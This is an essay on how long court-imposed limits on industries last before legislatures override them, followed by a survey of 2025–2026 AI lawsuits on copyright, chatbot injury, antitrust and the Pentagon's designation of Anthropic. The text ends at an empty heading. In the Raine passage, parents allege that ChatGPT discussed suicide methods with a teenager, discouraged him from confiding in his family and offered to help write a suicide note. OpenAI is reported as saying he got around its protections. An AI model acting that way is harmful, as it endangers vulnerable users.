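The ruling that put gas producers under federal price control lasted more than 38 years, while the ruling against early tests of generic drugs lasted five months. Famous disputes like these can't show how often Congress overrides courts, because historians write about the rulings that Congress fought over, so legal scholars have tried to count every override.

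### The counts

*Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011* (Christiansen and Eskridge, 2014) gives the fullest count of these overrides. In an earlier count in 1991, William Eskridge, a Yale law professor, read the committee reports that explain each bill and found 121 Supreme Court decisions that Congress had overridden since 1967, more than expected. Those reports discussed court decisions much less after 1990, so he and Matthew Christiansen also searched the Court's decisions since 1964 in Westlaw, a legal database that flags cases a statute has superseded. They read the statute behind each flag and found that about half of the flags were wrong.

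The study found 286 overrides of 275 decisions. A statute counted as an override if it canceled the Court's rule, would have changed the result of the case, or would change the result of later cases. The study excluded rulings on the Constitution and on purely judge-made law.

Congress overrode roughly one in eight of the Supreme Court's decisions on statutes over the 45 years of the count. This estimate compares the 275 overridden decisions with the number that Congress could have overridden. An earlier study that Eskridge co-wrote covers 1,014 decisions on statutes between 1984 and 2006, which he and Christiansen put at more than 90% of the total. That makes at most 49 decisions a year, or about 2,200 over 45 years. The true share is probably lower than one in eight, because the Court decided more cases a year before the late 1980s and some of the 275 decisions were much older than 1967.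 Emenaker's figure for rulings on statutes was under 10%. Hettinger and Zorn (2005), in *Explaining the incidence and timing of congressional responses*, likewise treat overrides as rare and most decisions as final.

When Congress overrode a decision, it usually did so fairly soon, with a median delay of 4.6 years. The average was 11.4 years because a few decisions were very old, including one from 1806 that Congress partly overrode in 2005. Congress moved faster when it thought the Court had misread a statute, taking 3.5 years on average. These figures cover only the one in eight decisions that Congress overrode, so they don't show how long a typical ruling lasts.

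The total also includes both statutes that helped new industries and statutes that hurt them. It counts both cable television rulings, which Congress overturned to make cable companies pay, and the 1984 Betamax decision, which the 1998 rules on digital locks narrowed. Across intellectual property, Congress narrowed owners' rights more often than it widened them. Business groups testified on overrides more than anyone outside the federal government but often lost, largely because they were opposing civil rights laws that bound them as employers. Christiansen and Eskridge add that businesses may do better at keeping rulings they like off Congress's agenda, which a count of overrides does not measure.

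### What made an override more likely

The federal government was the most successful participant. The Justice Department or another federal agency played a noticeable part in 70% of the overrides, and Congress adopted the agency's view in three-quarters of those, or about half of all overrides. The government normally wins almost 70% of the statutory cases it argues in the Supreme Court, but it had won only about half of the ones that Congress later overrode.

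One of those defeats helped the nuclear industry get relief from punitive damages. Karen Silkwood, who worked at a Kerr-McGee nuclear fuel plant, was contaminated with plutonium, and her father sued on behalf of her estate. In 1984 the Supreme Court rejected arguments from the Justice Department and the nuclear industry and held, five to four, that federal nuclear law did not bar punitive damages under state law. In 1988 Congress barred punitive damages for nuclear accidents in which the government has agreed to cover the operator's liability.

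Overridden decisions were also more likely to have been closely divided or to have included an invitation for Congress to act. Decisions with a majority of only five or six justices, or with no majority opinion, made up 49% of the overridden group, compared with 40% of all the Court's cases. In one in five overridden decisions, justices explicitly invited Congress to change the result in a majority or concurring opinion, compared with one in fifty of the decisions left alone in a sample of seven yearly terms. The median override took a year and a half when a dissenter strongly urged Congress to act, and five years otherwise.

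Christiansen and Eskridge present these as correlations, and the technology cases show why. Holmes's opinion on player pianos and the Court's cable opinions invited Congress to act, and statutes followed. But Stevens invited Congress to look again at home taping, and Scalia wanted it to deal with Aereo, and Congress passed no statute on either point. Justices may invite Congress most often when they see that it is already interested.

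Courts often keep relying on precedents that Congress has overridden, according to *How Courts Do and Don't Respond to Statutory Overrides*, which draws on a study written with Brian Broughman.

### Why Congress slowed down

Christiansen and Eskridge count 75 congressional overrides in the 1980s, 104 in the 1990s and 28 in the 2000s. Law professor Richard Hasen had earlier used committee reports to date the fall to about 1991. According to Frost's *Academic highlight* (2014), Hasen found an average of 12 overrides per two-year Congress from 1975 to 1990, and 2.8 from 2001 to 2012.

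Hasen blamed party polarization. He argued that as moderate Republicans and conservative Democrats disappeared, the parties had less common ground on which to pass a bill, so more of the Court's decisions stood. Christiansen and Eskridge replied that Congress was more polarized in the 1990s than in the 1980s, yet it overrode more decisions. The Congress with the most overrides in their study was that of 1995–96, when a Republican majority faced a Democratic president.

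They also suspected that the impeachment of President Clinton in 1998 had exhausted the House and Senate Judiciary Committees, where most overrides begin. Their data did not support this, because the House committee kept producing bills that became law. They instead attributed the decline in overrides to a change in what Congress worked on. After 2001 it spent its time on terrorism, taxes, economic stimulus and health care, where courts matter less, and stopped revising the older statutes that judges interpret most often. It passed as many major laws as before, but few of them touched a Supreme Court ruling.

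James Buatti and Hasen answered that a count should include only "conscious" overrides, in which Congress expressly addressed the Court's decision. In *The Conscious Congress* (2015), Christiansen, Eskridge and Thypin-Bermeo argued for counting all overrides, because the balance of power depends on whose rule ends up as law and because a sponsor may have good political reasons not to mention the Court. They conceded that polarization had probably played some part, especially since 2010.

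Christiansen and Eskridge are more convincing about the 1990s, since no theory based on polarization alone predicts a peak in overrides then. Hasen's forecast has held up better. In 2014, Christiansen and Eskridge expected overrides to return, but said it would point to a lasting decline if Congress failed within the decade to override *Vance v. Ball State University*, a 2013 ruling that narrowed protection against harassment at work. Congress did not override it. Democrats have also struggled for more than a decade to pass a response to a 2013 ruling on voting rights, according to Roll Call's *In Congress, a bipartisan annoyance with the Supreme Court* (2026). That ruling rested on the Constitution, so neither count would include it. Both counts stop by 2012, before the current disputes over AI began.

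Ideology's effect on which rulings Congress overrides is less clear. Uribe, Spriggs and Hansford (2014) argue in *The Influence of Congressional Preferences on Legislative Overrides of Supreme Court Decisions* that Congress is more likely to override a decision the further it lies from the views of the legislators whose votes decide whether a bill passes. Hettinger and Zorn had found no such link. Ideology probably matters little for new industries. The hard bargaining over the generic drug, satellite and 1998 copyright bills was between industries, and hardly anyone in either party then voted against them.

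### Six music technologies

Rosenblatt and Singer asked how long copyright law took to settle around each new way of distributing music. They measured from when a technology became a mass medium to the last court decision or statute that significantly changed the law for it.

| Technology | Became a mass medium | Last significant legal event | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonograph records | 1901 | Statute, 1971 | 70 |
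| Radio | 1924 | Statute, 1995 | 71 |
| Home taping | 1966 | Court decision, 1984 | 18 |
| Digital files | 1999 | Court decision, 2011 | 12 |
| Interactive streaming | 2001 | Statute, 2018 | 17 |
| User uploads, such as YouTube | 2005 | Court decision, 2013 | 8 |

The times have generally shortened. Rosenblatt and Singer suggest that copyright owners stop pressing for a legal answer once their income moves to something newer, as it did from cassettes to compact discs and from downloads to streaming. They also warn against drawing conclusions from so few data points.

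Their method can also understate the time for newer technologies, because it counts only to the last legal event so far, and newer technologies have had less time to produce another one. The same table made in 1930 would have counted only to the 1909 Copyright Act for the phonograph, giving it eight years, the same as YouTube. In Europe, where a 2019 directive reopened the subject, Rosenblatt and Singer put the time for user uploads at 14 years or more.

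Courts seem to settle these questions faster than legislatures. The three technologies whose last event was a court decision took 8 to 18 years, and the three that ended with a statute took 17 to 71. These timings don't measure how long a court limit lasts, because the count can start decades before anyone sues.

### Nineteen limits on industries

The disputes over pianos, drugs, telephones and the rest allow a closer estimate if it counts only rulings the industry lost. Nineteen limits imposed by such rulings have a clear starting date. The table leaves out vaccines, small aircraft and cigarettes because companies faced many lawsuits and no single ruling set a starting date. It dates each override to the first statute or ballot measure that gave the industry even partial relief.

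Legislatures never overrode some court limits. The standard way to include these is a Kaplan-Meier estimate, which counts each limit for as long as an override was possible and then removes it from the group. Dropping them or treating them as if they ended today would be a mistake. The limit on Aereo counts as 12 years without an override. The ban on planting engineered alfalfa counts as almost four years, because the Department of Agriculture ended it and left Congress nothing to override.

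All 19 limits were in force when Congress lifted the first, on generic drug tests, so 18 of 19, or 95%, survived. The sugar beet limit then left the group because an agency had ended it, leaving 17 when Congress reversed the libel ruling against Prodigy. Of those, 16 survived, which brought the surviving share to 16/17 of 95%, or 89%. The rest of the last column follows the same method.

| Limit | Years | What ended it | Limits left in the group | Share not yet overridden |
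|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic drug tests | 0.4 | Congress, 1984 | 19 | 95% |
| Engineered sugar beets | 0.5 | Agency, 2011 | | |
| Online services, libel | 0.7 | Congress, 1996 | 17 | 89% |
| Fingerprint scans | 1.5 | Illinois legislature, 2024 | 16 | 84% |
| Satellite television | 1.6 | Congress, 1999 | 15 | 78% |
| Telephone companies, surveillance | 2.0 | Congress, 2008 | 14 | 72% |
| Video recorders | 2.2 | Supreme Court, 1984 | | |
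| App-based drivers | 2.6 | California voters, 2020 | 12 | 66% |
| Engineered alfalfa | 3.8 | Agency, 2011 | | |
| Mountain Valley Pipeline | 4.9 | Congress, 2023 | 10 | 60% |
| Online services, copyright | 4.9 | Congress, 1998 | 9 | 53% |
| Computer repair | 5.6 | Congress, 1998 | 8 | 46% |
| Aereo | 12.4 | Still standing | | |
| Regional telephone companies | 13.5 | Congress, 1996 | 6 | 39% |
| Drug and diagnostic patents | 14.7 | Still standing | | |
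| Google and unclaimed books | 15.7 | Still standing | | |
| Natural gas prices | 24.4 | Congress, in part, 1978 | 3 | 26% |
| Napster | 25.8 | Still standing, though weaker since 2026 | | |
| MP3.com | 26.6 | Still standing | | |

By this estimate, legislatures had lifted 28% of the limits after two years, half after about five and a half years, and 54% after ten. Counting only the 11 limits that legislatures lifted would give a typical duration of 2.6 years, less than half as long. Nine of those 11 overrides came within six years, so a limit that lasts six years has a good chance of lasting many more.

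With so few cases, the usual margin of error puts the share of court limits still standing after ten years anywhere from about 22% to 71%. The estimate also assumes that limits that left the group early would have been overturned at the same rate as the rest. That is doubtful for sugar beets, since farmers who depended on the engineered seed would probably have gone to Congress if the department had not helped them.

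Player pianos and cable television do not belong in the table, because those industries won in court and then lost in Congress. Counting them as overrides, after 16 months and nine and a half years, would treat those defeats as escapes from court constraints. It would also lower the share of rulings still standing after ten years from 46% to 41%. Adding the video recorder makers' 1984 victory, which still stands, would bring the share back to 44%, so the mistake has little effect on the overall figure.

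### What a hand-picked list leaves out

A much larger error comes from how such a list is made. People know about the generic drug ruling because a famous statute reversed it, and about Prodigy's libel case because of Section 230. A company that lost, paid and changed its product without asking for a new law leaves little for historians to write about. The table omits such rulings, nearly all of which would count as limits that lasted.

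If for each limit in the table there was another that has been forgotten and still stands after 26 years, the share lifted within ten years would fall from 54% to 25%. It would take about 50 forgotten limits to bring the share down to one in eight, which is roughly the share for Supreme Court decisions on statutes. That many is conceivable over a century of new industries. But one in eight is probably too low for rulings that threaten a whole industry, since many of the Court's decisions affect nobody with the means to lobby. The true share is probably between one in eight and one in two, and the table doesn't contain enough information to narrow that range.

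The table also shows the decline in overrides since the 1990s. Courts imposed ten of the 19 limits after 2000. Congress has lifted two, a state legislature and a state's voters each lifted one, a federal agency ended two, and four still stand. Both limits that Congress lifted, on the surveillance suits and the pipeline's permits, directly involved the federal government. Congress has lifted none of the post-2000 limits that arose from ordinary commercial disputes.

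### What the lifted limits had in common

Six conditions might explain why legislatures lifted some court-imposed limits and left others in place. The conditions come from the same cases used to test them, so they are bound to fit these cases better than they would fit new disputes.

The condition that fits best is that opponents also wanted something from the legislature, as they did in the generic drug, satellite and 1998 copyright bargains. Broadcasters after *Aereo* and large technology companies after *Alice* needed nothing from Congress, and no bargain followed. The fight over video recorders is a partial exception, because the studios wanted a statute but each side could still hope to win in the Supreme Court.

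United and wealthy opponents can delay legislation for a long time, even when they eventually lose. Long-distance companies and newspaper publishers helped keep the regional telephone companies under a judge's supervision for more than 13 years. Industries did not need to bargain when their opponents were weak or scattered. Nobody organized against overturning the Prodigy ruling, and AT&T's customers had little influence in Congress.

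Industries usually had to make concessions to win relief when their opponents could block it, though the surveillance and pipeline statutes required none from the companies. Concessions were not always enough, since the cigarette companies offered them and still did not get relief.

At least five of the 11 overrides passed as part of a larger bill that Congress wanted for other reasons. Satellite relief was in a spending bill, the pipeline's permits were in a budget deal, and Section 230 was in the 1996 telecommunications law. Congress also used this route for a federal dam in Tennessee. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the dam's construction to protect a small fish, the snail darter, and urged Congress to reconsider the law. Congress first created a procedure for exemptions, which did not save the dam. In 1979 it exempted the dam itself in a law that funded energy and water projects.

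By contrast, none of the stand-alone bills to legalize home taping, MP3.com's service and broader drug patents passed. But leaders choose what goes into a large bill and may favor proposals that already have enough support, so some of the overrides that passed in large bills might have passed alone.

**Users about to lose a service.** A deadline for losing a service fits the outcomes better than the number of users does. Satellite subscribers faced such a deadline, and Uber and Lyft created one in California, but video recorder owners never faced one. Napster and the video recorder both failed to get legislation, though each had more users than the satellite companies stood to lose.

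**Support from the executive branch.** The telephone companies' immunity closely fits Christiansen and Eskridge's finding, because the Bush administration asked for it. The Commerce Department had urged regulators to help subscribers in the satellite case. But executive support did not always bring quick success. The Justice Department recommended lifting much of the telephone decree in 1987, nine years before Congress replaced it, and Eisenhower vetoed a gas bill whose aims he shared. Industries have also won without executive support. In 1995 a Clinton administration task force opposed limits on online services' copyright liability, and California's attorney general was suing Uber and Lyft when voters sided with the companies.

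Wealth explains less than people usually assume. Drug companies have failed since 2012 to restore the patents they lost, and gas producers needed 24 years to get even partial relief. The generic drug makers were poorer than the companies they beat in 1984, and the computer repair firms that won an exemption in 1998 were small. But money did keep Uber and Lyft in business long enough to seek legislation, while Napster and Aereo did not last that long.

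## What limits have courts placed on AI developers so far?

So far, courts have constrained the leading AI developers much less than they constrained Uber and Lyft, which could afford to keep operating while they fought in court. The AI developers are richer still. As of early December 2026, the most expensive limit on a frontier AI developer is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay for pirating books. American judges have also restricted how Google distributes its Gemini chatbot and allowed a mother to sue a chatbot company over her son's death. A German court has barred OpenAI from using certain song lyrics.

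### Two judges on AI training

Developers copy a text when they train a language model on it, so they need either the owner's permission or a legal defense. Most rely on fair use. To decide whether it applies, a judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

Two federal judges in San Francisco applied that test to AI training within two days of each other in June 2025. The first case, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), concerned the books used to train Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries in 2021 and 2022. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of buying them. In 2024 the company began buying millions of printed books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages.

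Judge William Alsup ruled on each of these uses separately. He found that training was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative", meaning that Anthropic used the books for a very different purpose than their authors had intended. Scanning books that Anthropic had bought was also fair use, since the company only replaced paper copies with digital ones. Keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use, and Alsup sent that claim to trial.

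His ruling on training depended on what the authors argued. He assumed that the finished models could reproduce books almost word for word. But Anthropic's software filtered what users saw, and the authors did not claim that Claude had ever given anyone a copy of their work. A plaintiff who can show such copies has a stronger case.

The second case, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), was a suit by thirteen authors over Meta's Llama models. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licenses but turned to pirate libraries after finding that publishers often did not hold the rights it needed. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but wrote that this kind of training would probably be illegal in most cases, because a model can flood the market with works that compete with the ones it learned from. He called this market dilution. The authors had barely raised this point and offered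 no evidence for it. They argued instead that Llama could reproduce snippets of their books and that Meta had cost them license fees, and Chhabria called both arguments "clear losers".

Both judges found training transformative, and both ruled for the developer. They disagreed about competition. Alsup thought authors could no more complain about competing books from an AI model than about those by schoolchildren who had learned to write from their work. Chhabria answered that teaching schoolchildren to write does not let one person produce countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time. The judges also disagreed about piracy. Chhabria excused Meta's downloads because he saw them as a step toward training, but he left open a claim that Meta had shared pirated books with other people while downloading them.

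Neither ruling binds any other judge, and Chhabria's covers only the thirteen authors. His comments on dilution did not decide the case, but in them he told later plaintiffs what evidence to bring. He also thought it "ridiculous" to suggest that losing such cases would stop AI development. In his view, a developer that loses on fair use will usually have to buy a license, and will have to stop only if it cannot or will not pay.

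### What Anthropic paid for the pirated books

In July 2025 Alsup let the *Bartz* plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone whose books Anthropic had taken from two of the pirate libraries. Copyright law sets damages for each work, so this multiplied Anthropic's possible losses, and the company agreed to settle in August. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who later took over the case, approved the settlement on July 20, 2026 in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

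The settlement covers 482,460 works, far fewer than seven million, because many files were duplicates and the class included only books registered with the Copyright Office in time. The table shows what a court could have awarded for the same works.

| Basis | Per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for an innocent infringer | $200 | $96 million |
| Ordinary minimum, also the most common award | $750 | $362 million |
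| Settlement | About $3,100 | $1.5 billion |
| Maximum for willful infringement | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic paid about four times the usual award and about 2% of the $72 billion maximum. A jury would probably not have awarded anything near the maximum, but even a tenth of it would have been nearly five times the settlement. Anthropic could afford the settlement, since it announced that it had raised $13 billion the same week the settlement became public.

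Owners claimed 91% of the works covered by the Anthropic settlement. The judge cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they had requested to about $101.5 million, and each claimed work should now bring in $3,127, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Authors whose publishing contracts are still in force usually split that equally with the publisher.

Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, but it may keep training on books it has obtained lawfully. The authors gave up claims over past copying and training, but they can still sue over anything Claude produces and over Anthropic's conduct from August 25, 2025 onward. Owners of 1,802 works opted out, and about 100 of the authors and publishers who did so have filed their own suits.

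At least three appeals followed in August 2026. Two came from law firms that wanted a share of the fees, and one from an author who objected to the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books. The judgment will not be final until the appeals end.

### The first appellate ruling

The first appeals court ruling on AI training came on September 29, 2026, when the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware decided a dispute over legal research between Thomson Reuters and Ross Intelligence. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of each point of law in a court opinion. Ross, a start-up, built a rival search engine that answered plain-language questions with passages from court opinions.

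To teach its software what a good answer looks like, Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos, each with one legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labeled from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor's staff turned thousands of Westlaw headnotes into questions. Most of the passages labeled "great" were the ones Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross trained its software on the memos, but the finished product showed customers only public court opinions and none of Thomson Reuters' writing.

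In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), a unanimous panel agreed with the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its use was not fair. Judge Montgomery-Reeves, writing for the panel, held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that the use was unfair because Ross had used them for a very similar purpose to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross had advertised its product against Westlaw by name, and some law firms had switched.

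The judge called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's software was not generative AI, because it never wrote anything new. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers nonetheless expected plaintiffs to test her reasoning in the pending suits almost immediately. Madigan expressed the same view in the title of his article for the Copyright Alliance, a group of copyright owners, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026).

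The ruling helps plaintiffs answer developers' common argument that training is harmless as long as the finished model does not reproduce the text. Ross lost even though its software never reproduced a headnote. But Ross wanted the headnotes to build a replacement for the service that had produced them. Few novelists could argue a chatbot that also writes software and answers medical questions is meant to replace their books, though a newspaper whose readers now ask a chatbot for the news might have a stronger case.

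Authors Alliance, which favors wide access to knowledge, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the panel misapplied the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, nobody can own the words for an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways, so a headnote that closely tracks a judge's own statement of the law may contain little that copyright can protect.

Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. Appeals courts grant few such requests. The ruling restrains nobody directly, since Ross closed in 2021, but it binds federal trial judges in Delaware, where most of the large American developers are incorporated. Authors may be able to sue those developers there, though a developer could ask to move the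 case to California.

### The *New York Times* case

The largest pending copyright case is in Manhattan, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling about a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft together. They include suits filed by the Authors Guild in September 2023 and the *New York Times* that December. In September 2026 both sides asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial, and by November 6 he had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists Ken Burns and Joseph Stiglitz among the publishers' supporters, and library associations and the Electronic Frontier Foundation among the companies'. The Justice Department also supports the companies.

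The news publishers are suing over 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). At the ordinary minimum of $750 per work, damages would be $8.1 billion, more than five times what Anthropic paid in *Bartz*. The sum would be much lower if the court counted each day's newspaper, rather than each article, as one work. Even so, the case carries a larger risk than *Bartz* did, because the publishers are challenging training itself as well as the way OpenAI obtained the text.

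Unlike the authors in *Bartz*, the news publishers also claim that users received copies of their work. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for verbatim passages and found 24, or fewer than one per 800,000 conversations. That count comes from one side's expert and excludes close paraphrases. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court that training was likely fair use, but that a chatbot likely infringes when it fetches a web page and repeats it in an answer. If Judge Stein agrees, OpenAI could keep its models but might have to pay for much of what its search features show.

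In May 2025 a magistrate judge in the suit ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted. That order ended in September 2025, and the court later made OpenAI hand over 20 million conversations with the names removed. These are temporary orders about evidence, but few other court orders have made a frontier AI developer change its daily practice.

Stein had not ruled by early November. Plaintiffs keep filing new suits, and *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) counted eight that month.

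### Munich, London and Hamburg

In a ruling that went further than any American court's, a Munich court ordered OpenAI on November 11, 2025 to stop storing the lyrics of nine well-known songs in its models and reproducing them in its answers. It also held the company liable for damages. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued over the lyrics, which ChatGPT would recite in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the models contained the lyrics and that storing them there was copying. European law lets companies copy texts to analyze them, but the court held that this exception does not cover a model that keeps the texts. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling and said it was considering an appeal.

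A filter could stop ChatGPT from reciting a song, but the lyrics would remain in the model because they are spread across billions of numbers that also encode everything else the model learned. To comply fully, OpenAI would need to license the lyrics or retrain the model, and a license is much cheaper.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had taken nearly the opposite view of what a model is. Getty Images had sued Stability AI, whose Stable Diffusion software makes pictures from written descriptions. Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that any had taken place in Britain, and argued instead that the finished model was an illegal copy imported into the country. The judge rejected this because the model did not store Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow claim over images generated with its watermark. The two courts had different evidence, since the model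 in the Munich case had reproduced lyrics nearly intact. The London court later let Getty appeal on the import question.

In December 2025 an appeals court in Hamburg ruled against a photographer who had objected when LAION, a nonprofit that assembled links to billions of images for AI training, copied one of his pictures. The Hamburg and Munich rulings suggest that German law allows copying to prepare training data but does not allow a model that can reproduce the originals. Higher courts may still rule differently.

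### Chatbots and the people they hurt

Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed the technology. The companies asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing mainly that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes.

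On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go forward. She held that the companies had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (large language model) are speech, and she was not prepared to treat them as speech at that stage. She also held that the app counted as a product under Florida's law on defective products for Garcia's claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

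That distinction between design and ideas may be hard to maintain, because much of the danger a companion chatbot poses to a lonely teenager comes from what it says, which its designers shape through training. But the ruling let a family's lawsuit get past the first stage, where many earlier suits over video games and films had ended.

No higher court reviewed Conway's ruling. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Two months earlier, Character Technologies had stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters, without a court order.

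In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, brought the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI, *Raine v. OpenAI*. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help write a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI weakened its safeguards before releasing the model he used. OpenAI answered that he had broken its rules by getting around its protections, and that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits against the company followed in California that November.

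The Raines want damages and an injunction requiring OpenAI to verify users' ages, automatically end conversations about self-harm, and submit to regular audits by an independent monitor. If the court granted the injunction, it would set a safety standard for a leading developer. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the suit, but these are voluntary and it can withdraw them at any time.

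Most lawyers have doubted that Section 230 covers text that a company's own model generates. Character Technologies did not rely on it when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss the case against it. OpenAI raised it in *Raine*, and also argues there that Adam Raine's misuse of ChatGPT caused his death.

OpenAI has fared better under libel law. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued, and a Georgia judge ruled against him in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could make mistakes and the journalist had quickly found that the story was false. Walters also could not show that OpenAI had been careless or that he had lost anything. Someone who lost a job over an invented accusation would have a stronger case.

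### Google's search remedy

The broadest court order now governing an AI product came from a case about search engines. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, largely by paying companies such as Apple and Samsung to make its search engine the default. By the time he chose a remedy in September 2025, he thought chatbots had "changed the course of this case", because they were the first serious threat to Google Search in years. He did not want Google to use the same kind of contract to win the chatbot market too.

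His order lasts six years and covers Gemini as well as search:

- Google may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute Search, its Chrome browser, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. It also may not make a phone maker take Gemini in order to get its other apps.
- Google may still pay for its products to be the default, but such contracts can last only one year.
- Google must give qualified competitors some of the data behind its search engine and sell them search results for a time. AI companies can qualify. OpenAI had asked Google for access to its search results in 2024, and Google had refused.

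The Justice Department had wanted more, including a forced sale of Chrome, which Mehta refused to order. The department had also proposed making Google sell its stakes in AI companies such as Anthropic, but dropped that idea in March 2025.

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to postpone its duty to share data, but not the limits on its contracts, until the appeal was over. The Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeal in February, and the case is now before the federal appeals court in Washington. Even if the order survives, it regulates how Google sells Gemini but does not restrict what Google builds or set safety requirements.

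### Orders no court has given

No court has ordered a leading developer to stop training its models, withdraw a frontier model from use, or meet a safety standard. The Munich ruling applies to nine songs. American judges have declined to go further. When music publishers asked a federal judge in California to stop Anthropic from training on their lyrics, she refused in March 2025 because they had not shown that money would be inadequate compensation. Two months earlier, she had approved an agreement in which Anthropic promised to keep its filters meant to stop its models from reciting lyrics and to apply them to new models. That promise is enforceable in court and is probably the closest any American court has come to supervising how a frontier model behaves.

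Part of the reason is what plaintiffs have asked for. Authors want payment, and a ban on training would end the business they hope to license their work to. Most injury suits begin after someone has been harmed, when a judge's main remedy is damages. Someone suing to prevent a future harm would first have to show that it was likely and that they were at risk, and nobody has won such a suit against a frontier AI developer.

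### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026 a government department, not a judge, imposed one of the most serious restrictions on any AI developer. Anthropic had asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it keep a supplier's products out of defense work. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

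This limit comes from the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, which the appeals court declined to remove. In August, however, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. An industry needs a higher court or a legislature to escape a rule made by a court, but the Pentagon could also free Anthropic at any time by withdrawing the designation.

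## What are AI companies and their critics asking governments to do?

The Pentagon could restrict Anthropic on its own authority, but no president can rewrite copyright law or the rules for injury suits without Congress. The executive branch can still influence both by telling a judge how it reads the law, sending Congress a plan, vetoing a bill, or suing a state over its statute. The Trump administration has mostly used these powers to help AI developers. Its support could matter if developers need a statute, since Congress adopted an agency's view in about half of the overrides that Christiansen and Eskridge studied.

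### The White House plan for Congress

On March 20, 2026, the White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), four pages of nonbinding recommendations to Congress. The administration wrote that it believes training AI models on copyrighted works is lawful, but it acknowledged that others disagree and supported letting the courts decide. It asked Congress not to take any action that would affect their decision.

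It did suggest that Congress let copyright owners negotiate with AI companies as a group, which antitrust law might otherwise forbid. But it said any such law "should not address when or whether such licensing is required," so the law would not itself give owners a right to be paid.

Leaving the question to judges suits the developers for now. They won the first two rulings on generative AI, and if Congress stays out, it can't make them pay as it made player piano makers and cable companies pay after they won in court. In 2025 OpenAI asked the administration to preserve American models' ability to learn from copyrighted material, and this plan does so as long as judges allow it. If judges stop allowing it, the same advice would leave developers without help from Congress.

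Some of the developers' critics also prefer the courts. At the Axios round table in March, Chris Lewis of the advocacy group Public Knowledge said his group supported the court process because copyright law already protects artists well.

The White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and bar states from regulating how companies develop models. States would keep laws that apply to everyone, including those against fraud and those that protect children and consumers, but they could not "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models."

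The effect on lawsuits depends on the word "penalize". If it covers only fines, victims could still sue for damages. But Crossan, Franco and Serafino read it as a limit on liability in the law firm Holland & Knight's *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) described the plan as shielding developers from lawsuits. On that reading, people injured by a terrorist who had a model's help could not sue its developer under state law, though Weil most wants liability in cases like theirs. The plan would then resemble the 2005 law shielding gun makers. Adam Raine's parents would probably be less affected, because they blame ChatGPT itself rather than a criminal who used it.

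### The Justice Department's filing

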